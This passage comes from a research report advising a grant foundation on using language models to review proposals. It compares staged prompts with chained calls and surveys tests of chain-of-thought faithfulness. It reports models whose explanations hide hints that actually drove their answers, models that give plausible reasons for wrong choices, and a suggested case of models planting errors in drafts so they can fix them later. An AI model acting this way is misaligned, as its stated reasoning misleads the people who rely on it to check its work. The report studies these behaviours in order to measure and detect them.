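Extra text in the context can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave reasoning models the same maths problems with and without other text in the context. With the extra text, the models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average, and their accuracy on olympiad problems fell by 9% to 15%. A model may therefore reason less at each step when a staged prompt is full of attachments than when it is short.

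### Reasoning can increase position bias

The 2026 document test by Li and colleagues found less position bias with reasoning, but its questions had correct answers somewhere in the prompt. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested choices without a correct answer. They asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, with different expected returns and risks, and then swapped the portfolios. If u is the model's log-odds of choosing A in the original order and u′ its log-odds of choosing A after the swap, then

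position effect = (u + u′) / 2.

The model's preference between the portfolios cancels out, which leaves its preference for whichever one comes first. Option A always came first, so a bias towards the letter A would produce the same result.

Buchanan and Foster asked four of the models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table shows their results as the chance of choosing the first of two equally good portfolios. The last column shows the position effect divided by the weight the model gives to one percentage point of expected return.

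| Model | Chance of choosing the first, direct → with reasoning | Value of first place, in points of return |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 93% | 4.5 → 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 60% → 82% | 3.9 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% → 89% | 2.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% → 24% | 1.0 → −1.9 |

Reasoning strengthened the bias in three models and reversed it in the fourth. It also made the models more decisive in general, which would enlarge any effect on the log-odds scale, but the position effect still grew in all four after correcting for this (last column). A likely explanation is that the first sentences of the reasoning slightly favour one option, and the model then builds on them.

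Position mattered mainly when the options were close. Among seven models that answered directly, position determined none of the choices when one portfolio was clearly better, 14% when higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the two were equally good by the model's own standards. Position is therefore most likely to affect the foundation's results for proposals near its funding threshold.

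*Tampered ML* (2026) found order effects in stronger models on a task more like grant review. The models chose between an original machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw. They often chose correctly when the designs were presented in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly, its explanation identified the flaw 92.0% of the time, yet it had one of the most visible order effects. So a sound explanation in one order doesn't guarantee the same choice in the other.

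Reasoning also shows little sign of removing bias more generally. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on 30 tests of human-like cognitive biases. The reasoning models were no less biased, though 30 tests are too few to rule out a small difference in either direction.

### Steps that come after a hidden trace

A reasoning model writes the foundation's "Step 1" and "Step 2" in its final answer, after the reasoning trace. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that the final answer may itself be long. In the trace, the model may already have compared the methods with the prizes, considered a score of 7 and settled on 8. Step 1 can then present the 8 with reasons taken only from the proposal.

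The counting experiments make this a serious possibility. When the models reasoned first, they took the total almost entirely from the trace. If a model takes its step-one score from a trace in the same way, anything that shaped the trace, including the reputation paragraph, can affect the score. The order of the visible steps may then differ from the order in which the model used the information.

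Turning reasoning off, where the provider allows it, makes step one the first text the model writes, as in the instructed lists. This may be reasonable for short quotations and comments, but it could reduce accuracy if the review requires long calculations that the model doesn't write out as visible steps.

The foundation can also tell the model to keep to the same order while reasoning, but it can check this only if the provider shows the full trace. If the model mentions the prizes in the trace before settling on a text-only score, it has not followed the staged order. If it doesn't mention them, they may still have influenced the score, because the model can use information without mentioning it.

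## Splitting the stages into separate calls

A prompt chain keeps the reputation paragraph out of step one only if the first call omits it. If the foundation sends the complete file in both calls, asking first for a text-only score and then for a recommendation, the prizes can affect the first score just as they can in a staged prompt. The results might still improve because each call has a simpler task. The studies that compare staged prompts with chains mostly measure this benefit of dividing the work, not the effect of withholding material.

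### Writing in one call or three

*Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of one staged prompt with three separate calls. It used 100 BBC news articles, each with a request for a particular kind of summary. Under both methods, the model had to draft, criticise and revise its summary. GPT-4 then compared each summary with a baseline, the draft GPT-4 had written in the three-call version. The table shows the results for GPT-4's summaries.

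| Summary | Better than baseline | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged prompt, draft | 34 | 40 | 26 |
| Staged prompt, revised | 53 | 29 | 18 |
| Chain, revised | 77 | 14 | 9 |

The chain's revised summaries were clearly better by this measure, but they were also about 20% longer than the staged ones. The judge found fewer omissions in them but more irrelevant material, so length may explain part of the advantage. Two postgraduate students compared the final summaries of 30 articles for each of three models. They preferred the chain 41 times and the staged prompt 20 times, with 29 ties. For GPT-4 alone, they preferred the chain 14 times and the staged prompt 8 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

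Sun and colleagues suggest that the staged prompt leads to a "simulated refinement process", in which the model puts errors into the draft so that it can correct them later. With GPT-3.5 and the open-weight model Mixtral, they found that the staged prompt's revised summaries were only about as good as the chain's first drafts. They also found that GPT-3.5's critiques scored much higher in the staged prompt than in the chain (52 against 25, on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness), although the staged prompt's final summaries were worse. The higher critique scores fit their explanation because planted errors would be easy to find.

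The staged model could plant errors in its draft to criticise later, because its prompt already includes the request for a critique, while the chain's first call includes only the request for a summary. But a weak draft is easier to criticise whether or not its errors were planted. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, also showed no sign of planting errors, since its staged drafts beat the chain's drafts 34 times and lost 26 times.

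Even with separate calls, the model may give a cautious score that leaves room for adjustment if the foundation's first call mentions that a reputation check will follow. The first call should therefore leave out the later instructions as well as the later evidence.

*Prompt Chaining in Practice* (Lazarev, 2025) compared a single prompt with a three-stage chain for writing a digest of a month's research on education. The single prompt failed in three of six runs, twice because the model listed topic summaries without combining them and once because the digest was off-topic. The chain succeeded in its only run, but a chain that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of doing the same, so one run can't show that the chain is more reliable. The chain's digest overlapped slightly more with an expert's version (0.507, against an average of 0.486 for the successful single-prompt runs). That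 gap could also come from the instructions, because the single prompt ruled out a topic-by-topic breakdown and the chain's last prompt asked for one.

### When a wrong answer is costly

There is stronger evidence for dividing the work in Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. They gave models multiple-choice questions and a scoring rule, and let them refuse to answer. Under the strictest rule, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 8 and a refusal scored 0. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

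p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−8) = 9p − 8.

Answering gains points on average only if p, the probability of being right, is above 8/9, or about 89%. At 95% confidence the model should answer, because it gains 0.55 points on average, but at 85% it should refuse, because answering loses 0.35. If a right answer gains g points and a wrong one loses c, the model should answer when p is greater than c / (g + c).

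The task has three steps: answer the question, estimate the probability that the answer is right, and apply the rule. Wu and colleagues put these steps either in one staged prompt or in three separate calls. They tested six models from 2024 on medical licensing questions (MedQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA), with three wordings of each prompt. The table gives the average score per question under the strictest rule.

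| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule | −0.619 | −0.412 | −3.661 |
| Scoring rule, no steps | −0.573 | −0.361 | −3.471 |
| Staged prompt | −0.600 | −0.389 | −3.434 |
| Prompt chain | −0.162 | 0.012 | −1.312 |

Listing the steps in a single prompt made almost no difference, while splitting them into a chain of separate calls avoided much of the loss. On two of the three datasets, the chain's average score was still below 0, the score a model would get by refusing every question. Results varied widely between models. GPT-4o scored 0.475 on MedQA with the chain, up from 0.166 with the staged prompt.

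Reasoning models also needed the chain of separate calls. On GPQA, o3-mini scored −1.94 with the staged prompt and −0.52 with the chain, and DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.68 and −0.23, respectively.

The models seem to have been able to apply the rule but often didn't when they also had a question to answer. They refused 93% to 99% of bets that could only lose in a plain betting task, but only 6% to 42% with the same payoffs on GPQA questions. They also calculated expected values far more often in the chain than in the staged prompt.

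When the penalty for a wrong answer was small, the chain scored slightly below the staged prompt on all three datasets. With 8 points for a right answer and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, even a random guess among four options gains 1.25 points on average, so a model should never refuse. The chain still refused to answer some questions.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the call that estimated confidence should receive the answer letter alone or the letter with the reasoning behind it. With the letter alone, the estimates were more accurate and the final score was higher in 10 of 12 comparisons. Presumably a persuasive argument makes an answer seem more certain whether or not the answer is right. If the foundation wants a second call to judge how reliable a score is, it should probably not pass that call the paragraph defending the score.

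### When information arrives in pieces

When material is withheld, the model responds before it has everything, which can make its answers worse. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, which tested 15 models on six tasks: writing code, database queries, commands for other software, table captions and summaries, and solving maths problems. They split each instruction into fragments, and a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. For comparison, they also gave the model the original instruction whole, and all the fragments as a list in one message.

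In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it has the melting rate will give three hours. Once it has the rate, which is 8 an hour, it has to change the answer to five hours, because Jay gains only 12 an hour.

The models' performance fell by 39% on average when they received the fragments one at a time. When they received all the fragments in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models did worse in the conversations even though they could answer after every turn and got credit for their best attempt.

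Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. A model's good runs (90th percentile) scored only 16% lower than when it got the whole instruction at once, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The gap was still about 30 points in the two models they tested with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero.

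The models often answered too early and then built on their own guesses. On the coding and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The problems that models answer early may differ from the ones they discuss first, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that early answers cause the failures. But later attempts also grew longer, as if the models kept adding to old solutions. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those from a single complete prompt.

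Repeating the fragments helped only partly, as the results on four of the tasks show:

| How the model got the fragments | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contained everything the model needed, and the model had an extra attempt. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than it did with a single message. The main difference was that the old conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, remained in the context. Laban and colleagues advise users to collect all the requirements in one message and start a new conversation.

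Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of those old answers directly. In finished conversations with five models, they kept the user's messages, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had clearly hurt the result. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the score, although most replacements changed nothing. Rerunning a failed conversation can also improve the result, but in a check with Qwen3-14B, replacements helped more than reruns. Early replies therefore cause some of the failures, but deleting all of them doesn't fix the problem in general, perhaps because many contain useful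 work.

Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B to hold back its answer until it had the whole task raised its accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. The training also covered the final answer, so holding back may not account for the whole gain.

Splitting a task does not always make a model perform worse. In the first version of their study, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had two models translate a German document, giving them two sentences per turn. Neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once, probably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones.

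The foundation's first call is more like the translation than the snowball problem. The model has the whole proposal and all the criteria, so it can finish the text-only score before the reputation paragraph arrives. If the foundation instead sent the methods first and the budget three messages later, and asked for a running score, the model might defend a score it gave before it received the costs.

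### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Li and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 and found that the loss varied with model and task. Models that did better with a complete prompt didn't necessarily lose less accuracy in conversation.

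The loss was smaller when models could search a collection of documents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions across messages and tested ten models with seven search methods. Each question required facts from several documents. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. For some search methods, much of the loss came from rewording the question as a set of clues, before any splitting. Repeating the earlier clues nearly removed the loss for some of the other systems.

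Tests of speech models show why the list of fragments in one message is a necessary control. In *SCB* (2026), GPT-4o Realtime answered 70.0% of the original questions correctly, 81.6% when the fragments came in one message, and 76.6% when they came in separate messages. The new wording made the questions easier, and splitting them took away part of that gain. Without the control, the rise from 70.0% to 76.6% would have made splitting seem helpful.

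### Choosing an arrangement

| Arrangement | What step one can use | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged prompt | Everything | Later material can influence step one | The steps need all the material, or tests show that the influence is acceptable |
| Chain with the full file in every call | Everything | More calls, and the model processes the file each time | Each step is hard enough to need its own prompt |
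| Chain that withholds later material | Only the contents of the first call | More calls, and step one may lack something relevant | Step one has to be independent |
| One conversation with material added by turn | Only the messages so far | Later replies can build on early mistakes | Each reply completes a separate piece of work |

The evidence that chains produce better work comes mostly from models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models may follow a long staged prompt much better, so the foundation shouldn't assume that dividing the work will still improve its reviews. The guarantee about access holds for any model, as long as the first call is separate and doesn't draw on a stored memory of earlier conversations.

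To get an independent text score, the foundation should use two calls, each with a complete task. The second call should start a new conversation, with one message containing the recorded score, the reputation paragraph and the rules for combining them. The blinded-copy experiment suggested that the second call shouldn't revise the first score.

A second call that gets only the score is cheap, but it can't detect that the first call misread the budget. Sending the whole proposal again lets the second call check the budget, but the foundation then pays to process those pages twice. Passing along exact quotations from the first call is a reasonable compromise. It is much like having a model recite the evidence and then solve the problem in a new prompt.

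The foundation also has to check the text of each proposal before the first call. Many proposals mention the applicant's laboratory, earlier grants or prizes, and including those sentences would reveal the applicant's reputation to the model.

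## Testing whether the written steps carried the answer

Suppose the foundation's model scores the methods, the plan and the budget, and then recommends funding. The model may have based its recommendation on the three scores or directly on the prompt. An investigator can often tell which by changing the written steps and asking for the answer again.

### Two routes from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the two possibilities with a diagram in which P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer:

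- through the steps: P → C → A
- directly: P → A

A model given a staged prompt can always answer directly from the prompt, without using the steps it writes. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Jia and colleagues require a faithful chain to be sufficient, complete and necessary.

A chain C is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer A, as measured by the entropy H(A | C). If someone who reads only the three scores would give "fund" a 90% chance, the entropy is 0.47 bits. At 50%, it is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer.

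A chain C is complete if, once C is known, also knowing the prompt P barely reduces uncertainty about the answer A. Written as conditional mutual information, this is I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. If a model writes identical comments and scores for two applicants but funds only the one whose prompt mentions prizes, its chain is incomplete.

A chain is necessary if changing it changes the answer. Reading transcripts can't establish whether it does. If a model chooses "fund" from the prompt and then writes three paragraphs of praise, the chain is sufficient to support the answer but wasn't necessary to produce it. A chain can also be necessary but incomplete, as when a model adds up its scores but includes an extra point for prizes without mentioning it.

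These properties concern the link between the steps and the answer, so a chain can have all of them even if the model used information out of the order the staged prompt asked for. For example, the prizes may have raised the methods score from 7 to 8 in step one, and so influenced the recommendation based on that score. Tests of the written steps can show whether the second stage used the first, but not whether the first stage ignored the reputation paragraph.

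### Damaging the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced several of the standard tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they collected 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences each.

In the truncation test, researchers cut each chain after every sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer with no sentences, the chain didn't change the answer. The researchers plotted how often the early answer matched the final one against the share of the chain the model had, and measured the area above that curve. The area is 0 if cutting never changes the answer, and it grows as the model needs more of the chain to reach its final answer.

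In the corruption test, researchers replaced one sentence of the model's written reasoning with a wrong version and let the model continue from there. One question asked what percentage of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer was 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

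| Questions | Accuracy without → with steps | Area, truncation | Area, corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68% → 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Harder school science | 88% → 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Easy school science | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing out steps changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On logic questions, the model relied on its steps fairly often but its accuracy rose by only one point, so the steps can influence answers without improving them much.

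Neither test is conclusive. A model may keep its answer after a step is corrupted because it did not use the chain, or because it used the chain and detected the error. Models also correct errors without saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. Conversely, an answer may change after the chain is cut short simply because a partial chain is an unusual text to answer from.

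Lanham and colleagues also tested two less obvious ways a chain might help. Extra tokens give a model more computation regardless of their content, so the researchers replaced the chain with rows of dots. Accuracy didn't rise. The wording might also carry information that human readers miss, so they had another model paraphrase the chain without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the content of the steps mattered rather than their phrasing. The test with dots is the weaker of the two because the model hadn't been trained to use dots.

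Truncation tests have since become more precise. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cuts the chain at every token and tracks the probability of the final answer, so it can detect a rise from 60% to 95% even when the model's preferred answer stays the same. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also use probes to check them for an early answer.

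How a task is divided also affects the result. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) used the truncation and corruption tests to compare prompting methods. Corrupted steps changed the answer most often under factored decomposition, in which the model answers each subquestion in a separate context. A prompt chain is similar, and its last call probably relies more on the earlier outputs for the same reason, which is that it has less other information to use.

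### Editing a rubric

The corruption test is easier to interpret when each edit implies exactly one new answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) used four tasks with this property, one of which is close to the foundation's task. In that task, the model read a student's answer to a chemistry question, marked six to eight statements about it as true or false, and gave a grade. Each statement had a fixed weight, so the true-or-false marks determined the grade.

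The researchers first checked whether the grade matched the model's own marks. Then they changed some marks, left the student's answer in the prompt and asked for the grade again. They did the same with short computer programs, where the model traced the variables step by step before giving the output. They tested 12 open-weight models with reasoning switched off. Results for three of the largest were:

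| Model | Grade matches marks | Also after the edit | Output matches trace | Also after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | 64% | 60% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 75% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 70% | 74% | 16% |

When Qwen3-235B's original grade had matched its marks, its new grade followed the edited marks about 84% of the time. By the same measure, it followed the edited program traces 22% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, and a model that is good at code can run it again and ignore the altered trace. It had no such shortcut to the grade, which required adding up the weights. Across all 12 models, the average drop after an edit was roughly 20 points on three tasks and 7 on the fourth, checking statements against tables.

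Calling all of these failures unfaithful is a little harsh. Many users would be pleased if a model returned a program's true output despite an error planted in the trace. Somov and colleagues therefore told two models that someone might have edited the steps and that the edited version took priority. The effects were uneven. With the strongest wording, Qwen3-8B followed its marks both before and after the edit in 63% of grading cases, up from 52%, but on a fact-checking task the figure fell from 31% to 21%.

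The models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. If the foundation's staff correct a wrong budget score and ask the model to continue, its recommendation may not change to match.

Giving the model a calculator worked much better than giving it instructions. When the model had to pass its marks to a tool that computed the result, the drop after an edit fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the problem was difficulty with the calculation. But the tool also takes the final decision away from the model, so it would prevent a deliberate shortcut as well as an arithmetic mistake. The foundation can use the same remedy without knowing the cause, by adding up the criterion scores in a spreadsheet.

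### Changing a step without changing its text

Editing a step may make the text contradict the prompt, and the model may react to the contradiction. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with activation patching, which leaves the text unchanged.

The researchers gave Qwen3-4B lists of invented facts of the form "the r of X is Y" and questions that required two to six look-ups in a row. The model wrote down the result of each look-up. For each step, the researchers prepared a variant with a different result and worked out which final answer would follow from it. They counted an intervention as a success only if the model switched to that answer.

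Editing the text succeeded in 88.2% of cases. Replacing only the activations at the step's tokens, in one layer, succeeded in 76.9%, compared with 11.3% for replacing them at a random place. So the model used most of its written steps.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps. This may be partly right, but even when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which should change everything that follows, the answer switched in only 83% of cases. Nearly half of the difference between the two methods could therefore arise because patching is a weaker intervention, since the layers below the patch still process the old word.

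A step can also depend on earlier steps in ways that the text doesn't show. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the earlier steps that a step logically needs with those that affect the model's predictions. If D₂ is the information that comes from the logically needed steps and D₁ is the information that comes from other earlier steps, the unfaithful share is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). In the foundation's case, a budget score that depended on an earlier remark about the team's fame would add to D₁. On mathematics and multi-step questions, a mismatch at the final answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but it had little consistent relation to whether the answer was correct. A sensible recommendation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the steps as written.

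### Planting a hint

The tests so far mostly check whether the written steps are necessary for reaching the answer. To test whether the steps include everything that influenced the answer, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer and see whether the steps mention it.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt's examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the real question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave plausible reasons for the wrong option.

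In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models. They added hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or false metadata that contained an answer. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

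The rates vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six types of hint and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three ways of classifying the same chains gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 points, so small differences between studies mean little.

An investigator's findings also depend on which text they read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. Someone reading only the visible answer would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of them. In 11.8%, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. The foundation's "Step 1" is part of the visible answer, where models mention hints less often than in their reasoning.

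Asking a model afterwards what it used is a poor way to test what its answer depended on. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned a hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials, but in response to a follow-up question they confirmed in 99.4% that they had seen it. The hint was still in the prompt, so a model could find it when asked, whether or not it had affected the answer.

A good objection to hint tests is that a hint can influence the answer through the chain without appearing in it. For example, a hint towards option C may lead the model to write arguments for C and then choose C because of them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this objection and proposes a check, which replaces each chain that failed the hint test with three dots and asks the model for the answer again. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the chain, even though the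 chain never mentioned the hint.

This objection changes the foundation's explanation of the problem more than its solution. If prizes lead the model to look for strengths in a proposal, the resulting comments may be the true basis of its score, but the score still depends on the prizes.

Jia and colleagues used hints to check whether more general measures of faithfulness work. They compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Most of the general measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but one measure of necessity, which compares the answer's probabilities with and without access to the chain of thought, ranked DeepSeek as more faithful.

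### Shuffling finished steps

A staged prompt specifies an order, so one test is to change the order of the steps. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) let three models reason normally, then shuffled the lines of each finished chain. They gave each shuffled chain back to the model that wrote it, with the start of a final sentence, such as "Thus, the answer is", so that the model had to answer at once. The test used science questions from GPQA-Diamond, mathematics problems from the AIME competition and programming problems from CodeElo.

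| Model | Science, no chain | Science, in order → shuffled | Mathematics, in order → shuffled | Programming, in order → shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 35.9% | 58.1% → 55.6% | 78.0% → 78.0% | 55.9% → 46.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.4% | 71.2% → 71.2% | 91.3% → 90.9% | 50.3% → 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.0% | 78.8% → 78.8% | 88.7% → 89.7% | 63.5% → 61.0% |

The two larger models did as well on science with shuffled lines as with ordered ones, and far better than with no chain. The loss from shuffling given in the paper's abstract is less than 0.5 points, but this doesn't hold for programming, where OLMo lost 9.6 points and GPT-OSS lost 6.9. Code has to be written in an order that works, and shuffled lines make that harder.

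The experiment shows that these models can read an answer off finished steps in almost any order, but not that they could have produced the steps in any order. In the cup game, a model might write "after swap 1: cup 3", "after swap 2: cup 5" and "after swap 3: cup 2". Anyone can shuffle these lines and still find the ball under cup 2, but the model needed the second line to write the third. Chen and colleagues say they tested only how models extract an answer.

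Part of this extraction is copying, because a finished chain usually states its answer. When the researchers masked every occurrence of the correct answer, GPT-OSS's score in mathematics fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the masked chain lowered it only slightly more, to 71.3%. The model could still recover many answers from what remained. One chain contained "21+49 = 70", so the sum remained after the 70 was masked. But the models didn't copy every stated answer. Inserting "Thus answer: 123." three times as often as the true answer appeared had no effect on an unshuffled chain.

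Order matters much more when a model learns to write steps. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 correct chains of thought and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Training raised its average score from 56.7% to 66.3%. When they trained it on chains with all the reasoning steps shuffled, it scored 56.1%, about the same as without this training.

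Wrong content did less harm. Models trained on chains with wrong final answers still scored 63.1%, and those trained on chains with 70% of their digits replaced at random scored 62.0%. The paper's conclusion that structure matters and content hardly does is too strong, because the score fell to 2.7% when every digit was random. Still, the results contrast clearly with the extraction test. A model trained on shuffled steps learns to write conclusions before the steps that support them, so on a new problem it doesn't have those steps to build on when it reaches a conclusion.

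### Rewarding dependence on order

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, used the shuffling of reasoning steps as a training signal. They argue that truncation and corruption change the information in the chain as well as its structure, so a model may react to the missing or false information without having followed the reasoning. Shuffling reorders the steps without changing their content.

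For each correct solution, they compute

F = ℓ(original order) − average of ℓ over several shuffled orders,

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer. If a one-token answer has a probability of 90% after the ordered steps and 60% after shuffled ones, F is about 0.4. Among correct solutions to the same problem, those with a higher F earn a larger reward.

Gemma-3-4B, trained with shuffling on two kinds of puzzle, scored 46.8% on five unseen kinds. It scored 41.8% when the reward depended only on correct answers, and 43.8% with the best other chain-based reward. With 500 test problems, the gap between 46.8% and 43.8% could be due to chance. Rewarding sensitivity to truncation gave 34.2%, below the untrained model's 37.0%. The model trained with shuffling also mentioned influential hints more often, in 34.0% of cases compared with 20.2% for the strongest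 alternative.

This doesn't contradict the finding that large models can read shuffled chains. F responds to small changes in probability that leave the answer the same, and Yu and colleagues used a much smaller model on different tasks. A low F would also be a poor reason to distrust a chain, since the order may matter when a model writes its steps but not when it reads them back. A high F can mislead too, because a chain full of phrases such as "the previous result" is hard to follow when shuffled, whether or not the model did the work the chain describes.

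### Hard tasks and easy ones

Many of the results suggesting that a model doesn't use its written steps to reach an answer come from questions it can answer without them. Anthropic notes that its hint questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that a model might be unable to hide its reasoning on harder ones.

In early experiments, Lanham and colleagues gave models of different sizes sums with 2 to 16 numbers. Writing out the steps changed the answer less often when the sum was easier or the model larger. On seven of their eight question sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. A stronger model can therefore do without steps that a weaker one needs, so results from old or small models don't carry over to current ones.

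In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual steps without altering them. They stopped a chain of reasoning after each step, let the model continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. They call a step consequential if it changes this rate by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, a remark about checking for errors did not change the rate. A similar remark later led the model to a wrong sign in the coordinates of a point, and the rate rose from about 52% to 94%.

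Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off almost always wrote at least one consequential step when solving hard AIME problems, but did so less often on easier school and textbook problems. Other language models that read the solutions were not good at telling which steps mattered, especially in correct solutions, so the foundation is unlikely to be able to tell by reading them either.

Resampling measures whether a particular step made a difference, not whether the model needed to write steps. If a model adds 16 numbers correctly every time by writing partial sums, no single step changes its chance of success, because every continuation writes the remaining sums. Cutting the steps short and making the model answer immediately would show that it depends on the partial sums.

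A harder task doesn't guarantee that a model relies on its written steps. In the look-up experiment by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, patching a step switched Qwen3-1.7B's answer to the predicted one in 68.4% of cases with two look-ups, but in only 29.7% with six. Some of the failures to switch may come from ordinary mistakes in the remaining look-ups, since the model has to get all of them right to reach the predicted answer. For Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79% throughout.

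A current model can probably score a grant proposal without writing out steps, so the steps it does write may have little effect on its recommendation. A foundation can test this by changing one criterion score in the model's text from 8 to 3 and having the model continue from there. If the recommendation stays the same, it didn't depend on that written score.

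## Looking inside the model for when the answer is settled

Editing a written score can show whether the foundation's recommendation depended on it, but not when the recommendation was settled. The model may already have been likely to recommend funding before it wrote anything, and then written an 8 to match. Researchers have three main ways to look for this.

### Probing, forcing and steering

Suppose the foundation uses an open-weight model and records 1,000 reviews. For each one, it saves the vector x from one layer at the last token of the prompt, together with the recommendation the model later gave. It can then train a probe by choosing weights w so that

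P(fund) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))

fits the recommendations in 800 of the reviews. If the probe also predicts the other 200 well, the vectors contained information about the recommendation before the model wrote its first word.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that simple probes of this kind did little better than chance at predicting the final answer from a single token's vector in a long chain of thought. Their attention probes did much better. These learn which tokens matter and combine the vectors from all the text so far.

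Forced answering needs no training and works like the truncation test. The investigator cuts the chain, adds a phrase that forces an immediate answer, and records the probability of each option. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that letting the model continue without such a phrase would be useless if its output has no randomness, because it would reproduce the ending it had already written, wherever the cut came.

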